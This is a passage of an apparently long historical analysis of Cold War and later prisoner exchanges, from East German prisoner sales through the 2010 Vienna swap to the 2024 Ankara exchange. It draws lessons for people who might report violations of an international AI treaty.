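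An AI treaty reporter would resemble these expensive prisoners more than the cheap ones, because the offence would probably count as espionage, the sentence would be long, and an engineer's education would raise the price.

### Did the income lead to more arrests or longer sentences?

Selling prisoners gave East Germany a reason to imprison more people. The most direct evidence that it did so comes from a trial in Dresden in October 1974. The Gedenkbibliothek report describes how the prosecution asked for 18 months for a woman accused of failing to report an escape attempt. Just after the hearing closed, a second prosecutor arrived with an instruction from the chief prosecutor in East Berlin to ask for two years. The judge and the prosecutor agreed to exceed the original request. The prosecutor told the judge that this would not hurt the woman and added, "Remember, the republic needs hard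 currency."

The remark shows that a local official connected the length of a sentence with income, but it does not establish why East Berlin wanted two years. Still, East Germany had a financial motive for long sentences, because the price could rise with the sentence and the time left to serve. Bonn refused to pay the full rate for prisoners near the end of their terms, partly so that East Germany could not hold people as long as possible and still collect it.

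By the 1980s the East German government could no longer afford to stop selling prisoners, and Wölbern found that its planners counted on a new agreement every year. Purchases rose from 1,105 prisoners in 1983 to 2,236 in 1984 and 2,669 in 1985. East Germany may only have sold more of the people it already held, though the increase raises the suspicion that it jailed people to sell them. Family departures, which brought in money without anyone having to go to prison, rose even faster, from 5,487 in 1983 to 29,626 in 1984.

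Historians also disagree about who thought of the trade. Wölbern has argued that East Germany, and specifically Volpert, offered it to the West because the country was short of foreign currency. His evidence includes a note by Volpert that dates Vogel's first meeting with von Wedel to October 1963, after Bonn's first purchase. Koch instead trusts four participants who remembered the church's approach as happening in 1962, and suspects that Volpert falsified the date to protect himself inside a ministry that disliked the idea. Either way, the Bundesarchiv summaries suggest that the idea came at least partly from the West. In December 1962 a leader of an association of former prisoners urged Chancellor Konrad Adenauer to offer goods for prisoners, citing a deal between the United States and Cuba. Weeks later, Vogel told the Stasi that a businessman had made such an offer.

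The best evidence against deliberate jailing for profit is that the trade damaged the work of the people who made the arrests. *Der politische Strafvollzug in der Ära Honecker* (Wunschik 2021) lists deterring imitators among the basic purposes of East German imprisonment. Prison became less of a deterrent once people knew that Bonn would pay for prisoners' release. Stasi officers complained that headquarters could send its first enquiry when a prisoner had been in custody for only eight days. In February 1987 the head of the Stasi's investigations department admitted that the purchases had largely removed the deterrent effect of prison sentences. He reported that in 1986 at least 146 people, 17.4 per cent of those jailed for wanting to emigrate, had provoked their own arrest to reach the West.

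Raschka found the same thing when he questioned 370 former political prisoners. About a third said they had counted on being bought out from the start. So the trade did put more people in prison, but partly because would-be emigrants used prison as a route out. There is stronger evidence that the trade lengthened sentences than that the state made extra arrests for money. The Dresden trial suggests that money affected at least some sentences, but none of this evidence shows that officials were ordered to arrest people for sale.

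### The exchange of June 1985

The United States traded prisoners for Eastern Europeans who had worked for American intelligence. On 11 June 1985, four Eastern bloc agents crossed the Glienicke Bridge in exchange for 25 people held in East Germany and Poland. Gwertzman (1985), in *U.S. Releases 4 and East Bloc 25 In Spy Exchange on Berlin*, quotes an American official calling it "the biggest spy swap" in memory.

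The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that 17 of the 25 were Germans and none was American. Most had been serving life sentences in East German prisons for working for American intelligence. Officials would not describe their offences, but a source in Washington said they had "been helpful to U.S. interests". They were therefore agents rather than people who had exposed a broken promise.

Marian Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer, was probably the prisoner the East wanted most. He had posed as a salesman for a Polish machinery company and bought secret documents from a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft. An American court sentenced him to life in prison in December 1981. Poland let Washington know it wanted him back, and talks began within months, before the FBI had arrested any of the other three prisoners. Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist, was serving eight years. Alice Michelson,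 a 67-year-old East German, had pleaded guilty and received ten years the week before the exchange. Penyu Kostadinov, a Bulgarian, was awaiting trial.

The talks lasted about three years and involved six governments. Vogel joined them after Zehe's arrest in 1983 and was soon acting for Kostadinov too. His joining later may be why John Martin, the American lawyer who took part, remembered more than two years of negotiation. On 22 May 1985 Vogel and his wife visited Zacharski in prison in Memphis to have him sign a statement for the State Department, according to Przystanek Historia's *Bridge of Unity Bridge of Freedom*. Vogel collected similar statements from the other three.

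Two of the 25 decided to stay in East Germany, for family reasons according to an American spokesman. They could apparently be released without going into exile, a choice the Soviet government had denied Ginzburg.

The ratio of roughly six to one is a misleading measure of how generous the exchange was to the United States, because "not every spy had the same value," as the historian Norbert Pötzl says in DW's *US-Russia prisoner swap triggers memories of Cold War Berlin*. Someone serving life in Bautzen might wait years until the West had an agent as valuable as Zacharski to trade. Christa-Karin Schumann, an East German physician sentenced to 15 years in 1979, also had to wait for a suitable trade. She got out in 1987, shortly before the East German leader, Erich Honecker, visited Bonn, and Time reported that West Germany gave up a convicted spy from its aircraft industry to get her. Shcharansky's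 release in 1986 also depended on captured agents.

### Why it could become a routine

West Germany regarded East Germans as its own citizens. Prisoners who crossed the border already spoke the language, had a right to a West German passport and often had relatives there. Their status as citizens also made the spending easy to defend at home. Adenauer spoke of "our brothers and sisters in the zone", and his government felt a special responsibility for them. An AI treaty reporter, by contrast, would usually be a foreigner to any government asked to pay.

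West Germany, in the middle of an economic boom, could bear the cost of about DM 130 million a year over the life of the scheme. East Germany needed Western goods and could not buy them with its own currency. Wölbern compares its position to standing in high heels in water up to the neck, because the trade had many drawbacks for the government but it could not give it up. A state with healthier finances would have little reason to accept the damage to its courts and police.

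Vogel became more useful with each deal because both sides expected another one. Early in 1964 the West German justice ministry had refused to pardon three prisoners, saying that East Germany had broken its word in an exchange arranged through Kaul. Once purchases became annual, a broken promise would have put the next delivery at risk. The Americans had no such leverage over Moscow when Soviet officials obstructed the families of the prisoners freed in 1979.

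East Germany also insisted on secrecy, and in July 1964 it threatened to end the talks if Bonn disclosed them. Bonn planned to hide the reason for the releases even from the prisoners. The secret did not last, since West German newspapers wrote about the trade and prisoners told one another. One former prisoner told Raschka that the purchases had been like a tightrope walker's safety net. Knowing about them made the risk easier to take for people planning to flee. The Stasi complained about this in 1987, but East Germany put up with it because it needed the money.

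The trade ended with the East German dictatorship. In December 1989, a month after the Wall opened, Bonn agreed to release four jailed agents in exchange for 24 people held in the East, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn to Exchange 4 Spies for 24 Westerners Held in E. Germany*. Even after 26 years of purchases, East Germany still held prisoners it would give up only for its own agents.

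## Agents and an arms researcher: Vienna in 2010 and Cuba in 2014

On 9 July 2010 the United States and Russia exchanged fourteen prisoners at Vienna airport, in their largest such deal since the Cold War. Ten Russian agents, whom the FBI had arrested less than two weeks earlier, flew to Moscow. Four men whom President Dmitry Medvedev had just pardoned flew west. Three of them were former intelligence officers. The fourth, Igor Sutyagin, was a civilian arms researcher who said he had never spied for anyone, and American officials agreed.

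### Twelve days from arrest to handover

Most of the ten were "illegals", Russian intelligence officers who live abroad for years under false names and without diplomatic cover. FBI agents arrested all ten on 27 June. The Department of Justice's *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States* (2010) gives the charge as conspiracy to act as unlawful agents of Russia. It lists eleven defendants, one of whom was still at large.

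On 8 July all ten pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court. They had to state their real names and give up certain assets, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Russian Agents Plead Guilty and Are to Be Removed* (2010). In return, Russia agreed to free four people jailed "for alleged contact with Western intelligence agencies". That wording let the United States accept all four without saying which of them, if any, had worked for it.

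American officials were considering an exchange before they made the arrests. The idea came up on 11 June at President Barack Obama's first briefing on the case, The New York Times reported. Medvedev was due at the White House on 24 June, and an exchange offered a way to break up the spy ring without ruining relations with Russia. Officials told the newspaper that they had not made the arrests in order to bargain and had decided on an exchange only once the agents were in custody.

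Pen & Sword, the publisher of a book on the exchange by the espionage writer Nigel West, describes the deal as the culmination of a CIA plan to free one of the four, Gennady Vasilenko. The same description on Apple Books adds that the FBI made the arrests to gain the necessary leverage. Daniel Hoffman, then a CIA officer who followed the talks closely, recalls in The Washington Times (2025) that many people in the administration, including Vice President Joe Biden, opposed the arrests, and that the CIA director, Leon Panetta, had to win them over. His account is consistent with the publisher's claim, since the CIA would also have pressed for arrests if it hoped to free Vasilenko. But Hoffman does not mention such a plan, and a publisher's blurb is weak evidence for one.

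The CIA contacted the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the day after the ten were arrested, and Panetta then spoke to its head, Mikhail Fradkov, three times by phone, according to American press reports cited by The Moscow Times (2010). An American official told CBS News that the two men already had "a sound relationship" (*CIA's Panetta, Russian Spy Chief Negotiated Swap*). Hoffman thinks Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, wanted the illegals home at once because their arrest embarrassed the SVR and they might reveal secrets in prison.

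Russian officials offered one of the ten money and other benefits to consider the deal, according to The New York Times. That person was probably Vicky Pelaez, a journalist and the only one who was not a Russian citizen. Butler (2010), in *Spy-swap scientist pays a price for his freedom*, reports that she turned down $2,000 a month from the Russian government and was trying to return to her native Peru.

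The ten agents spent twelve days in custody before the exchange. The four men whom Russia released had waited years, until the arrest of people Russia wanted back made a trade possible.

### The three intelligence officers

Sergei Skripal had served about six years of his 13-year sentence for spying for Britain. Investigators found that he had earned about $100,000 over nine years, according to Meduza's *A hundred grand and hundreds of betrayed agents* (2018). The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, compared the damage he had done to that done by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West and was executed by firing squad in 1963. A court rejected Skripal's appeal.

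Alexander Zaporozhsky, a former SVR colonel, received the longest sentence of the four. He moved to the United States after retiring in 1997, and Russian authorities suspected him of sharing secrets with American intelligence there. They arrested him when he returned to Russia in 2001, and in 2003 a court sentenced him to 18 years for treason. He had served about nine years by the time of the 2010 exchange. The Moscow Times noted speculation in the Russian press that he had helped to expose Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two Americans convicted of spying for Moscow.

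Vasilenko's case is less clear. He had recruited agents for the KGB in Washington in the 1970s and 1980s. Soviet officers seized him in Havana in 1988, took him to Moscow and jailed him on a charge of spying for the West. Some former spies said Hanssen had wrongly identified him as a traitor. A man of the same name went to prison in 2005 for illegal possession of weapons, planting explosives and resisting arrest, but he was not charged with espionage. The Moscow Times could not confirm at the time that this was the same person. If it was, he had served about five years, and the United States had asked for a prisoner whose current conviction was unrelated to spying. West's publisher says Vasilenko had been the CIA's key source inside the KGB since 1979, which would explain the request.

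Commentators disagree about which side did better. Time called the exchange "an awful deal" for the United States because the arrested illegals made up a large part of Russia's programme. Gordon Corera, a BBC journalist who wrote a book about the illegals, argues the opposite in The Cipher Brief's *Author Gordon Corera Talks About the Russians Among Us*, pointing out that Russia gave up its own citizens, whom it regarded as traitors. He says the nearest American equivalent would have been releasing Ames and Hanssen to get a handful of CIA officers back. By that measure, releasing a prisoner jailed for treason is a major concession, however much the other government values the prisoner.

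### Igor Sutyagin's research and trial

Sutyagin headed a department at the Institute of the USA and Canada in Moscow, where he studied military technology and defence economics. The fullest account of his case is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Sutyagin v. Russia* (2011). On 27 October 1999, FSB officers searched his flat in Obninsk and took him to their office. They questioned him there for three days as a witness, without a lawyer, and warned him that refusing to testify was a crime. Sutyagin later said that everything in the charges came from his own statements, including those from these three days.

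The charges concerned reports he had written for Alternative Futures, a British consultancy whose representatives paid him and met him in London, Birmingham, Budapest and Brussels. Prosecutors said the representatives worked for American intelligence. In The Moscow Times' *Sutyagin Recounts Prison Life and Spy Swap*, Sutyagin acknowledged that he did not know whether the firm was a front, but he insisted that he had used only published material and said he had similar contracts with Swiss and Japanese companies. The director of his institute testified that Sutyagin had no access to state secrets at work and that the institute held none.

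The FSB began with 106 accusations against Sutyagin, one of them about an interview he had given to The Moscow Times, and by September 2000 had reduced them to 38 topics. A regional court in Kaluga heard the case during 2001, then sent it back to the investigators because the charges were too vague to show what information he had supposedly passed on. The judges also objected that government experts had assessed the material against a secret Defence Ministry list, which Sutyagin had never seen. They still kept him in custody. In July 2002 investigators charged him again, this time over five topics.

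In 2000, expert commissions cleared Sutyagin on two of the five topics, army readiness and the future structure of Russia's nuclear forces. They found that he could have taken this material from open publications and that it contained no secrets. In 2002, a new commission decided that all five topics contained state secrets. At the trial in Moscow, the judge excluded the two favourable reports because of procedural defects but admitted the unfavourable one, which Sutyagin said had the same defects. She also refused to ask the jury whether the information was secret or came from closed sources. In April 2004, the jurors found unanimously that he had collected information for American military intelligence in return for money and that he did not deserve leniency. He received a 15-year sentence.

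Sutyagin argued that he had no secrets to give away. Someone who reported a hidden violation of an AI treaty would have a weaker defence, because such a report is useful only if the information is not public.

### Failed requests for a pardon

Sutyagin's supporters first tried to get him out through an ordinary pardon. In January 2007, members of Putin's human rights council and a group of scientists and politicians asked him to pardon Sutyagin and Valentin Danilov, a physicist also convicted of treason. Within weeks, both men were punished for breaking prison rules. In a second appeal to Putin, the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Call to pardon Igor Sutyagin and Valentin Danilov*, the signatories said they doubted that this was a coincidence and accused the FSB of controlling the pardon process.

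Sutyagin spent 13 months under stricter conditions for having a mobile phone. He believes that officials contrived the incident to give Putin a reason to refuse the pardon. Putin refused it in June 2007, as Prima News reported in *Vladimir Putin refuses to show mercy for Igor Sutyagin and Valentin Danilov* (2007), and Medvedev later rejected another petition. The courts denied Sutyagin parole because of five minor reprimands, one of them for crumbs on his bedside table, his lawyer told The Moscow Times in *Sutyagin, Sentenced on Espionage Charges, Denied Parole*. The newspaper also reported that he had earned ten commendations. Neither appeals for mercy nor good behaviour had freed him by 2010, but Medvedev pardoned him within days once Russia had something to gain.

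### The confession

In early July 2010 guards moved Sutyagin from a penal colony near Arkhangelsk, in the far north, to Lefortovo prison in Moscow. He did not know why, but he began to guess when he noticed a bag belonging to Skripal and someone photographed him in a shirt and tie. Then staff took him to the warden's office to meet two Russian generals and three Americans from the embassy, who gave only their first names. They told him their governments had agreed on an exchange and that he was on the list. If he confessed, he would fly to Britain and could return to Russia whenever he liked.

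Sutyagin tested them by suggesting he might refuse. By his account, the Americans did not say directly what would happen, but the generals told him the deal was one list for another and that nobody would go free if he was difficult. He had no lawyer, and within two hours he had signed a confession that someone else had typed in advance.

He had several reasons for signing. His wife and two daughters had made a 70-hour round trip to visit him whenever they could, and he felt his relatives had been in prison with him. He also thought about the other prisoners on both sides. He told the Associated Press (2010) that he believed the deal covered 22 people, eleven of them in Russian prisons, and he would have liked to see more of his fellow academics on the plane. And he doubted that he could safely obstruct an agreement between two presidents. Butler reports that he described the choice to journalists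 as "honour for freedom".

It is doubtful that this was consent. The generals had made the freedom of three other men, and as far as he knew many more, depend on him. His mother told Amnesty International UK that he opposed the deal and saw it as an expulsion, according to *I spy with my little eye something prohibited under international law*. Amnesty argued that making him leave Russia against his wishes would amount to forcible exile, which international law prohibits. The American officials in the room may have had no power to change the Russian terms, but their presence helped make a forced confession look like part of an agreed procedure.

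### What the confession did to his reputation

Sutyagin's clemency petition acknowledged guilt in the crime for which he was convicted, so he was admitting to much more than writing some reports. According to the judgment, he had knowingly given secrets to American military intelligence for money and to damage Russia.

The exchange immediately damaged Sutyagin's reputation. As the planes left Vienna, The Washington Times (2010), relying on an Associated Press report, described the passengers as four Russians who had confessed to spying for the West. That was accurate, but it did not distinguish Sutyagin from the other three or mention how Russia had obtained his confession. Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, whose human rights committee had campaigned for Sutyagin, reported that people who had worked on his case found the victory bittersweet because they felt that his part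 in a spy exchange had in effect branded him a spy.

American officials did less to separate Sutyagin from the agents than they had for Anatoly Shcharansky in 1986, when they insisted that Shcharansky cross the bridge half an hour before the others. They denied that Sutyagin had worked for them and called his inclusion a humanitarian gesture. But they did not deny that the three officers had links with the CIA and MI6, and Sutyagin flew out of Vienna on the same American plane as those officers.

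A government can also use a confession years later. Putin pardoned the businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2013, after Khodorkovsky wrote to ask him for clemency. When someone at a later meeting remarked that Khodorkovsky had never admitted guilt, Putin replied that he had done so "indirectly" in the letter, according to VOA. TASS reported that Putin also said at the meeting that he thought the law required an admission of guilt for a pardon, which it does not. If he can treat even a request for mercy as a confession, an explicit confession is likely to be more useful to him.

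Such a confession would discredit an AI treaty reporter's evidence more if little else supported it. A signed statement that a foreign service had paid for the report would not explain away an undeclared data centre's electricity records, which others might be able to check without trusting the reporter. But if the case rested mainly on one person's eyewitness account, the confession could destroy it.

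Sutyagin limited the harm by denying the confession at once. He asked his mother to tell everyone he was not guilty, and his lawyer said Sutyagin had signed under duress, according to The Moscow Times' *Sutyagin Vows to Return From Britain* (2010). He had also maintained his innocence for more than ten years, so a statement he signed in two hours to leave prison was unlikely to persuade anyone who knew the background.

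His mother had feared that the confession would ruin his pending case at the European Court of Human Rights, but in May 2011 the court found that Russia had violated his right to liberty and, in two respects, his right to a fair trial, according to Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Strasbourg finds that Russia violated Igor Sutyagin’s right to liberty*. The judges recorded both the petition and his claim that Russian officials had coerced him. They did not declare him innocent, but their ruling on how Russia had treated him gave him an authoritative answer to people who cited the confession. A Russian convicted of treason today would have no such remedy, because Russia left the European human rights convention in 2022.

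### Exile without papers

Sutyagin could not rely on the generals' promise that he could return to Russia whenever he liked. He had signed a document confirming his pardon, but officials did not let him keep a copy and did not answer his enquiries. In an interview quoted in The Moscow Times' *Scientist in Spy Swap Fears New Arrest*, he said he feared arriving in Russia to find "a ticket to Arkhangelsk already prepared" for him.

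Butler writes that nobody met Sutyagin when he landed at a British air base, but that the authorities then drove him and Skripal to a London hotel. He had a six-month work visa and stayed with friends. The Moscow Times' *Sutyagin, Freed in Spy Swap, Yearns for Home* (2010) describes him talking to relatives that August about finding work in Russia. He had refused to let any of his family give up their home and job to join him, because he expected to go back. In May 2011 he was still living in London.

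### The poisoning of Sergei Skripal

Skripal also settled in England, in Salisbury. On 4 March 2018 officers of the GRU, the military intelligence service he had once belonged to, smeared the nerve agent Novichok on his front door handle. Passers-by found him and his daughter Yulia unconscious on a bench. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a 44-year-old with no connection to the case, came into contact with the poison that June and died on 8 July.

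The British government set up a public inquiry into her death under Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge, who published his report in December 2025. He concluded that Putin must have authorised the attack, and that the attackers expected it "to stand as a public demonstration of Russian power" (quoted in The Independent). Coast FM's *Salisbury novichok poisonings* (2025) reports that he also found failings in how the British authorities had looked after Skripal. But he did not think it had been unreasonable for them to judge, before the attack, that Skripal was at no significant risk of assassination.

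That second finding is worrying for anyone who might leave prison in an exchange. Skripal had a pardon, and nearly eight years had passed without an attack. Officials with access to secret intelligence had considered the danger and reasonably concluded that it was low. Some Western officials may have assumed that Russia would leave exchanged prisoners alone because attacking one would make future exchanges harder. That risk did not deter Putin in Skripal's case, if he considered it at all.

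Revenge is one possible motive. Corera thinks the attack showed that Putin was still angry about the 2010 arrests. Deterrence is another possible motive, and it fits the inquiry's conclusion better. A state loses some deterrence when it releases a traitor, and it can recover part of that by showing others that release does not make a traitor safe.

A civilian who had reported a treaty violation might be in less danger than a GRU colonel who had exposed his colleagues, but the precautions would still be a burden. After the poisoning, the authorities increased security for the others freed in 2010, and Corera said that all of them had since kept out of public view. Someone who had reported a violation and had to live that way would find it hard to testify openly about what they had seen.

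### Rolando Sarraff, freed by Cuba in 2014

On 17 December 2014 the United States and Cuba announced they would restore diplomatic relations, and Cuba freed a man who had spent about 20 years in prison for spying for the United States. The American government did not name him, but a former official identified him to reporters as Rolando Sarraff Trujillo, a 51-year-old former cryptologist in Cuba's intelligence directorate.

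The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was unusually open about what he had done. In a statement printed in Intelligence Community News as *ODNI makes statement on release of Cuban intelligence asset*, it credited his information with leading to the conviction of Ana Belén Montes, a senior analyst in American military intelligence, and of Walter Kendall Myers, a former State Department official, and his wife. His information had also helped convict members of a Cuban spy network in Florida. Three of the Cubans he had helped imprison went home in exchange for him. The office called the exchange fitting "in light of his sacrifice on behalf of the United States".

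Sarraff had thus helped to catch the agents who were later exchanged for him. Someone who reports a violation of an AI treaty would probably not do that, since a report about a data centre does not lead to the arrest of foreign agents.

The FBI arrested the Florida network in 1998, so for about 16 years the United States could have offered some of the prisoners it eventually gave up. News reports had named Sarraff as a candidate for an exchange in the years before his release, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Spy U.S. got in swap seen as invaluable*. Both sides lacked the political will for an exchange until their relations changed.

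His family did not hear from him at first. His sister told the Associated Press (*APNewsBreak*) that he eventually telephoned her in Spain to say he was free and doing fine. She would not say where in the United States he was living. His parents had still not heard from him when she spoke.

### Do services recover their own agents first?

The Vienna and Cuba exchanges suggest that intelligence services give priority to their own agents when choosing whom to ask for. Of the three intelligence officers freed in 2010, two had spied for the West and the third, Vasilenko, had allegedly done so. Corera notes that few other people accused of spying for the United States and Britain remained in Russian prisons at the time. By contrast, Sutyagin knew of at least eight academics still in jail on what he considered false charges, so, counting himself, at most one in nine of this group was exchanged.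 Neither he nor Hoffman mentions whether Washington asked for any of the others. The June 1985 exchange also consisted largely of people who had worked for American intelligence.

The services have practical reasons for this preference. They conduct the talks, so they can put their own people on the list, and they need future recruits to believe a service will not abandon its agents. The SVR evidently felt the same obligation, since it recovered all ten of its arrested agents before any stood trial.

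An AI treaty reporter could rely on that loyalty only by becoming an agent. Working for a foreign service might improve the reporter's chances of release, but it would also make the espionage charge true and invite the accusation that a rival government had commissioned the report.

Even agents who were given priority waited years for release: Skripal about six, Zaporozhsky about nine and Sarraff about 20. Sutyagin's ten years and eight months fall within that range, although he had no intelligence service backing him. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that being an agent helps a prisoner get onto the exchange list rather than get out sooner. The wait after that depends on arrests and politics that the service may not control.

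Sutyagin probably got his place because the United States held ten people whom Russia badly wanted and had few agents of its own to ask for, so it gave up little by adding a researcher. Sutyagin himself credits publicity. Amnesty International had campaigned for him, and in 2007 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had called for his release. But publicity alone was not enough, since the 2007 appeals to Putin had also named Danilov, who was still in prison when the plane left for Vienna.

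## The Ankara exchange of August 2024

On 1 August 2024 Russia and Western countries made their first exchange larger than the one in Vienna 14 years earlier. Russia and Belarus handed over 16 people at Ankara airport, and five Western countries gave up eight. Four of the 16 were treason prisoners: Vladimir Kara-Murza, Kevin Lik, Demuri Voronin and German Moyzhes. All four had British or German citizenship as well as Russian. The freed prisoners with only Russian citizenship had gone to prison for other offences.

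### Who was on the planes

Germany gave up Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence for murder and was the prisoner Russia wanted most. The United States released Roman Seleznev, convicted of credit card and bank fraud; Vladislav Klyushin, convicted over a scheme to trade shares on hacked company data; and Vadim Konoshchenok, who was on trial for smuggling American technology and ammunition to Russia. Slovenia released Artem Dultsev and Anna Dultseva, intelligence officers who had lived in Ljubljana posing as an Argentine couple. Norway released Mikhail Mikushin, an alleged spy who had posed as a Brazilian academic, and Poland released Pavel Rubtsov, a journalist suspected of working for Russian military intelligence.

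The Dultsevs' two children left with their parents, so the Turkish Foreign Ministry (2024) counted 26 people in all. Russia and Belarus freed 16 people, of whom 13 flew on to Germany and three to the United States.

The table lists these 16 people. The charges and sentences come mainly from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The Great Escape*, and several of the citizenships come from Euromaidan Press. Figures marked "at least" are usually counted from the date of sentencing because the date of arrest is missing. A dash means Novaya Gazeta Europe gives neither date.

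| Prisoner | Citizenship | Charge or conviction | Sentence | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Kara-Murza | Russian, British | Treason, "false information" about the army, role in an "undesirable" organisation | 25 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Demuri Voronin | Russian, German | Treason | 13 years | At least 1 year 4 months |
| Kevin Lik | Russian, German | Treason | 4 years | 1 year 5 months |
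| German Moyzhes | Russian, German | Treason | No trial | Over 2 months |
| Paul Whelan | American, British, Irish | Espionage | 16 years | At least 5 years 7 months |
| Evan Gershkovich | American | Espionage | 16 years | 1 year 4 months |
| Alsu Kurmasheva | Russian, American | "False information" about the army | 6½ years | About 9 months |
| Rico Krieger | German | Terrorism and other charges (Belarus) | Death, then pardon | At least 5 weeks |
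| Patrick Schöbel | German | Cannabis sweets | No trial | Over 5 months |
| Andrei Pivovarov | Russian | Role in an "undesirable" organisation | 4 years | 3 years 2 months |
| Liliya Chanysheva | Russian | Extremism | 9½ years | Over 2½ years |
| Ilya Yashin | Russian | "False information" about the army | 8½ years | At least 1 year 7 months |
| Ksenia Fadeyeva | Russian | Extremism | 9 years | At least 7 months |
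| Vadim Ostanin | Russian | Extremism | 9 years | – |
| Sasha Skochilenko | Russian | "False information" about the army | 7 years | – |
| Oleg Orlov | Russian | "Discrediting" the army | 2½ years | – |

### The demand for Krasikov

In August 2019 Krasikov, an FSB officer, shot Zelimkhan Khangoshvili dead in a Berlin park. Khangoshvili was a former Chechen commander living in exile in Germany. Vladimir Putin began pressing his security officials to get Krasikov back in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Putin and Krasikov knew each other well enough to have visited a shooting range together.

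Putin and President Joe Biden had agreed in Geneva in June 2021 that their intelligence services would talk about prisoners from time to time. That channel produced two one-for-one exchanges in 2022, including the exchange of the American basketball player Brittney Griner for the arms dealer Viktor Bout. Before the Griner deal, Russian officials had repeatedly offered her and Paul Whelan, a former US marine, in return for Krasikov. An American official recalled the Russians calling this "a spy for a spy", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *US-Russia prisoner swap*. Krasikov was in a German prison, so American officials doubted that the offer was serious, as DW's *Why Germany was key to prisoner swap deal with Russia* (2024) explains.

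They spent the next year looking for someone else Russia would accept. Slovenia arrested the Dultsevs in December 2022, and the CIA offered the couple for Whelan the following month, but Russia refused. In November 2023 Russia also refused a CIA offer of four arrested spies for Whelan and Evan Gershkovich. These dates come from *Behind the US-Russia prisoner swap* (2024), a New York Times reconstruction in The Irish Times. The office of Roger Carstens, the American envoy for hostages, was so short of people to offer that it searched a federal court database for Russian names. One person it found turned out to be an American citizen.

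FSB agents had arrested Gershkovich, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on 29 March 2023. Two weeks earlier the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, had told the head of the CIA, William Burns, that Putin still wanted Krasikov in exchange for Whelan. The Wall Street Journal suggests that Putin ordered the arrest because he thought Washington might accept terms for a well-known newspaper's correspondent that it would not accept for Whelan. The newspaper was writing about its own employee, but the timing supports its explanation, and Putin later linked Gershkovich's case to Krasikov's in an interview.

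For several days the White House avoided asking about Gershkovich through CIA contacts, in case Russia took this as an admission that he was a spy. It dropped the precaution because the Russian government was already treating him as one. American officials had shown the same concern over Anatoly Shcharansky in 1986.

### Berlin's reluctance

The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, raised Krasikov's release with the German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, in April 2023. She feared that freeing him would encourage Russia to take more hostages. Many German justice, intelligence and police officials found the idea repellent, and government lawyers drafted an opinion against it. The White House turned instead to the office of Chancellor Olaf Scholz, who thought a release difficult but possible. He wanted a formal American request first, so that he could present the decision as help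 for an ally. He also wanted to hide his willingness from Russia so that it would not demand more.

German law was a smaller obstacle than German politics. Section 456a, the clause on deported convicts, allowed the government to release Krasikov despite the court's ban on early release. The German parliament's research note *Absehen von der Vollstreckung von Freiheitsstrafen wegen Ausweisung* ("Refraining from enforcing prison sentences because of expulsion") describes this as a discretionary power, and DW points out that it applies whatever the crime or sentence. Krasikov therefore needed no pardon, and the German government did not have to question his guilt.

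### The plan to free Alexei Navalny

Scholz needed a prisoner whose freedom would justify releasing a murderer. The best candidate was Alexei Navalny, Russia's leading opposition politician. German doctors had treated Navalny after a nerve agent nearly killed him in 2020, and Scholz had visited him during his recovery. Christo Grozev, a Bulgarian investigative journalist and friend of Navalny's who had helped identify Krasikov, had been promoting the exchange for a year. He sketched it for Carstens on a napkin in a Washington restaurant, adding the imprisoned Americans on one side and some less important Russians on the other.

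In November 2023 Carstens met Roman Abramovich, a Russian businessman close to Putin, in Tel Aviv and asked him whether Putin would consider the exchange. Abramovich doubted it, but later reported, to his surprise, that Putin was open to the idea. On 16 January 2024 Scholz told Biden that he would give up Krasikov if the deal included Navalny, and on 9 February they agreed at the White House to pursue it. Navalny died in an Arctic prison camp a week later.

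Accounts differ on how close Navalny was to release. His colleague Maria Pevchikh said he should have been free within days, because someone had offered Putin the exchange early in February. The Irish Times and the BBC's *Two years, secret talks, high stakes* report that the United States had not yet put the proposal to Russia. Both accounts could be right if Pevchikh meant an informal approach like the one through Abramovich. According to RFE/RL, Putin said some weeks later that he had been ready to let Navalny go on condition that he never return.

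The Russian authorities attributed Navalny's death to natural causes, while his family and many foreign leaders blamed Putin. OSW suggested that someone may have killed him to prevent the exchange. The known history of the talks does not directly support this, and it is hard to reconcile with Putin's reported interest in the deal, unless he never intended to go through with it. Navalny's death shows a weakness in any fallback that depends on negotiation. The prisoner remains in the hands of the jailing state while other governments decide, which had taken Germany most of a year.

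### The offer of 25 June and the handover

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was meeting Gershkovich's parents on the day Navalny died. He told them he still saw a way forward. He then asked his staff for new options that would be politically acceptable in Berlin, according to the White House's *Background press call on today's multilateral prisoner exchange* (2024). Stanovaya argues that Navalny's death also made the humanitarian case for a deal more obvious to German leaders, since other prisoners could clearly die the same way.

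In the spring Biden sent the formal request that Scholz had wanted. By May the German foreign intelligence service had opened its own talks with Russia, with Philipp Wolff as its negotiator. Scholz approved Krasikov's release on 7 June. Accounts disagree about when he promised Biden, "For you, I will do this." The Irish Times reports a more cautious version in the January phone call, American officials place the promise around the February visit, and the BBC places it in June. Scholz probably agreed in principle during the winter and committed to a particular list in June.

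On 25 June CIA officers met their Russian counterparts in a Middle Eastern capital and proposed an exchange of about two dozen people. Hansler, Atwood and colleagues report in *Inside the ‘painstaking’ negotiations that led to the biggest prisoner swap* that this offer was the first to include Krasikov. Russia accepted it by mid-July with few changes, and the handover took place 37 days after the offer. Stanovaya thinks the approaching American election made both sides more flexible, because a new president might have undone two years of work.

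The talks were hard to keep secret. Late in 2023 Gershkovich's mother, Ella Milman, went on television and accused the American government of doing too little. The State Department responded by disclosing that it had made Russia several offers, and the Russian foreign ministry complained that publicity was "drowning" her son. Milman feared that she had wrecked the talks. She also approached Scholz at a dinner in New York, lobbied his chief of staff at Davos and twice appealed to Biden in person. These private appeals probably did more for her son than the interview, since the deal still needed Scholz's consent.

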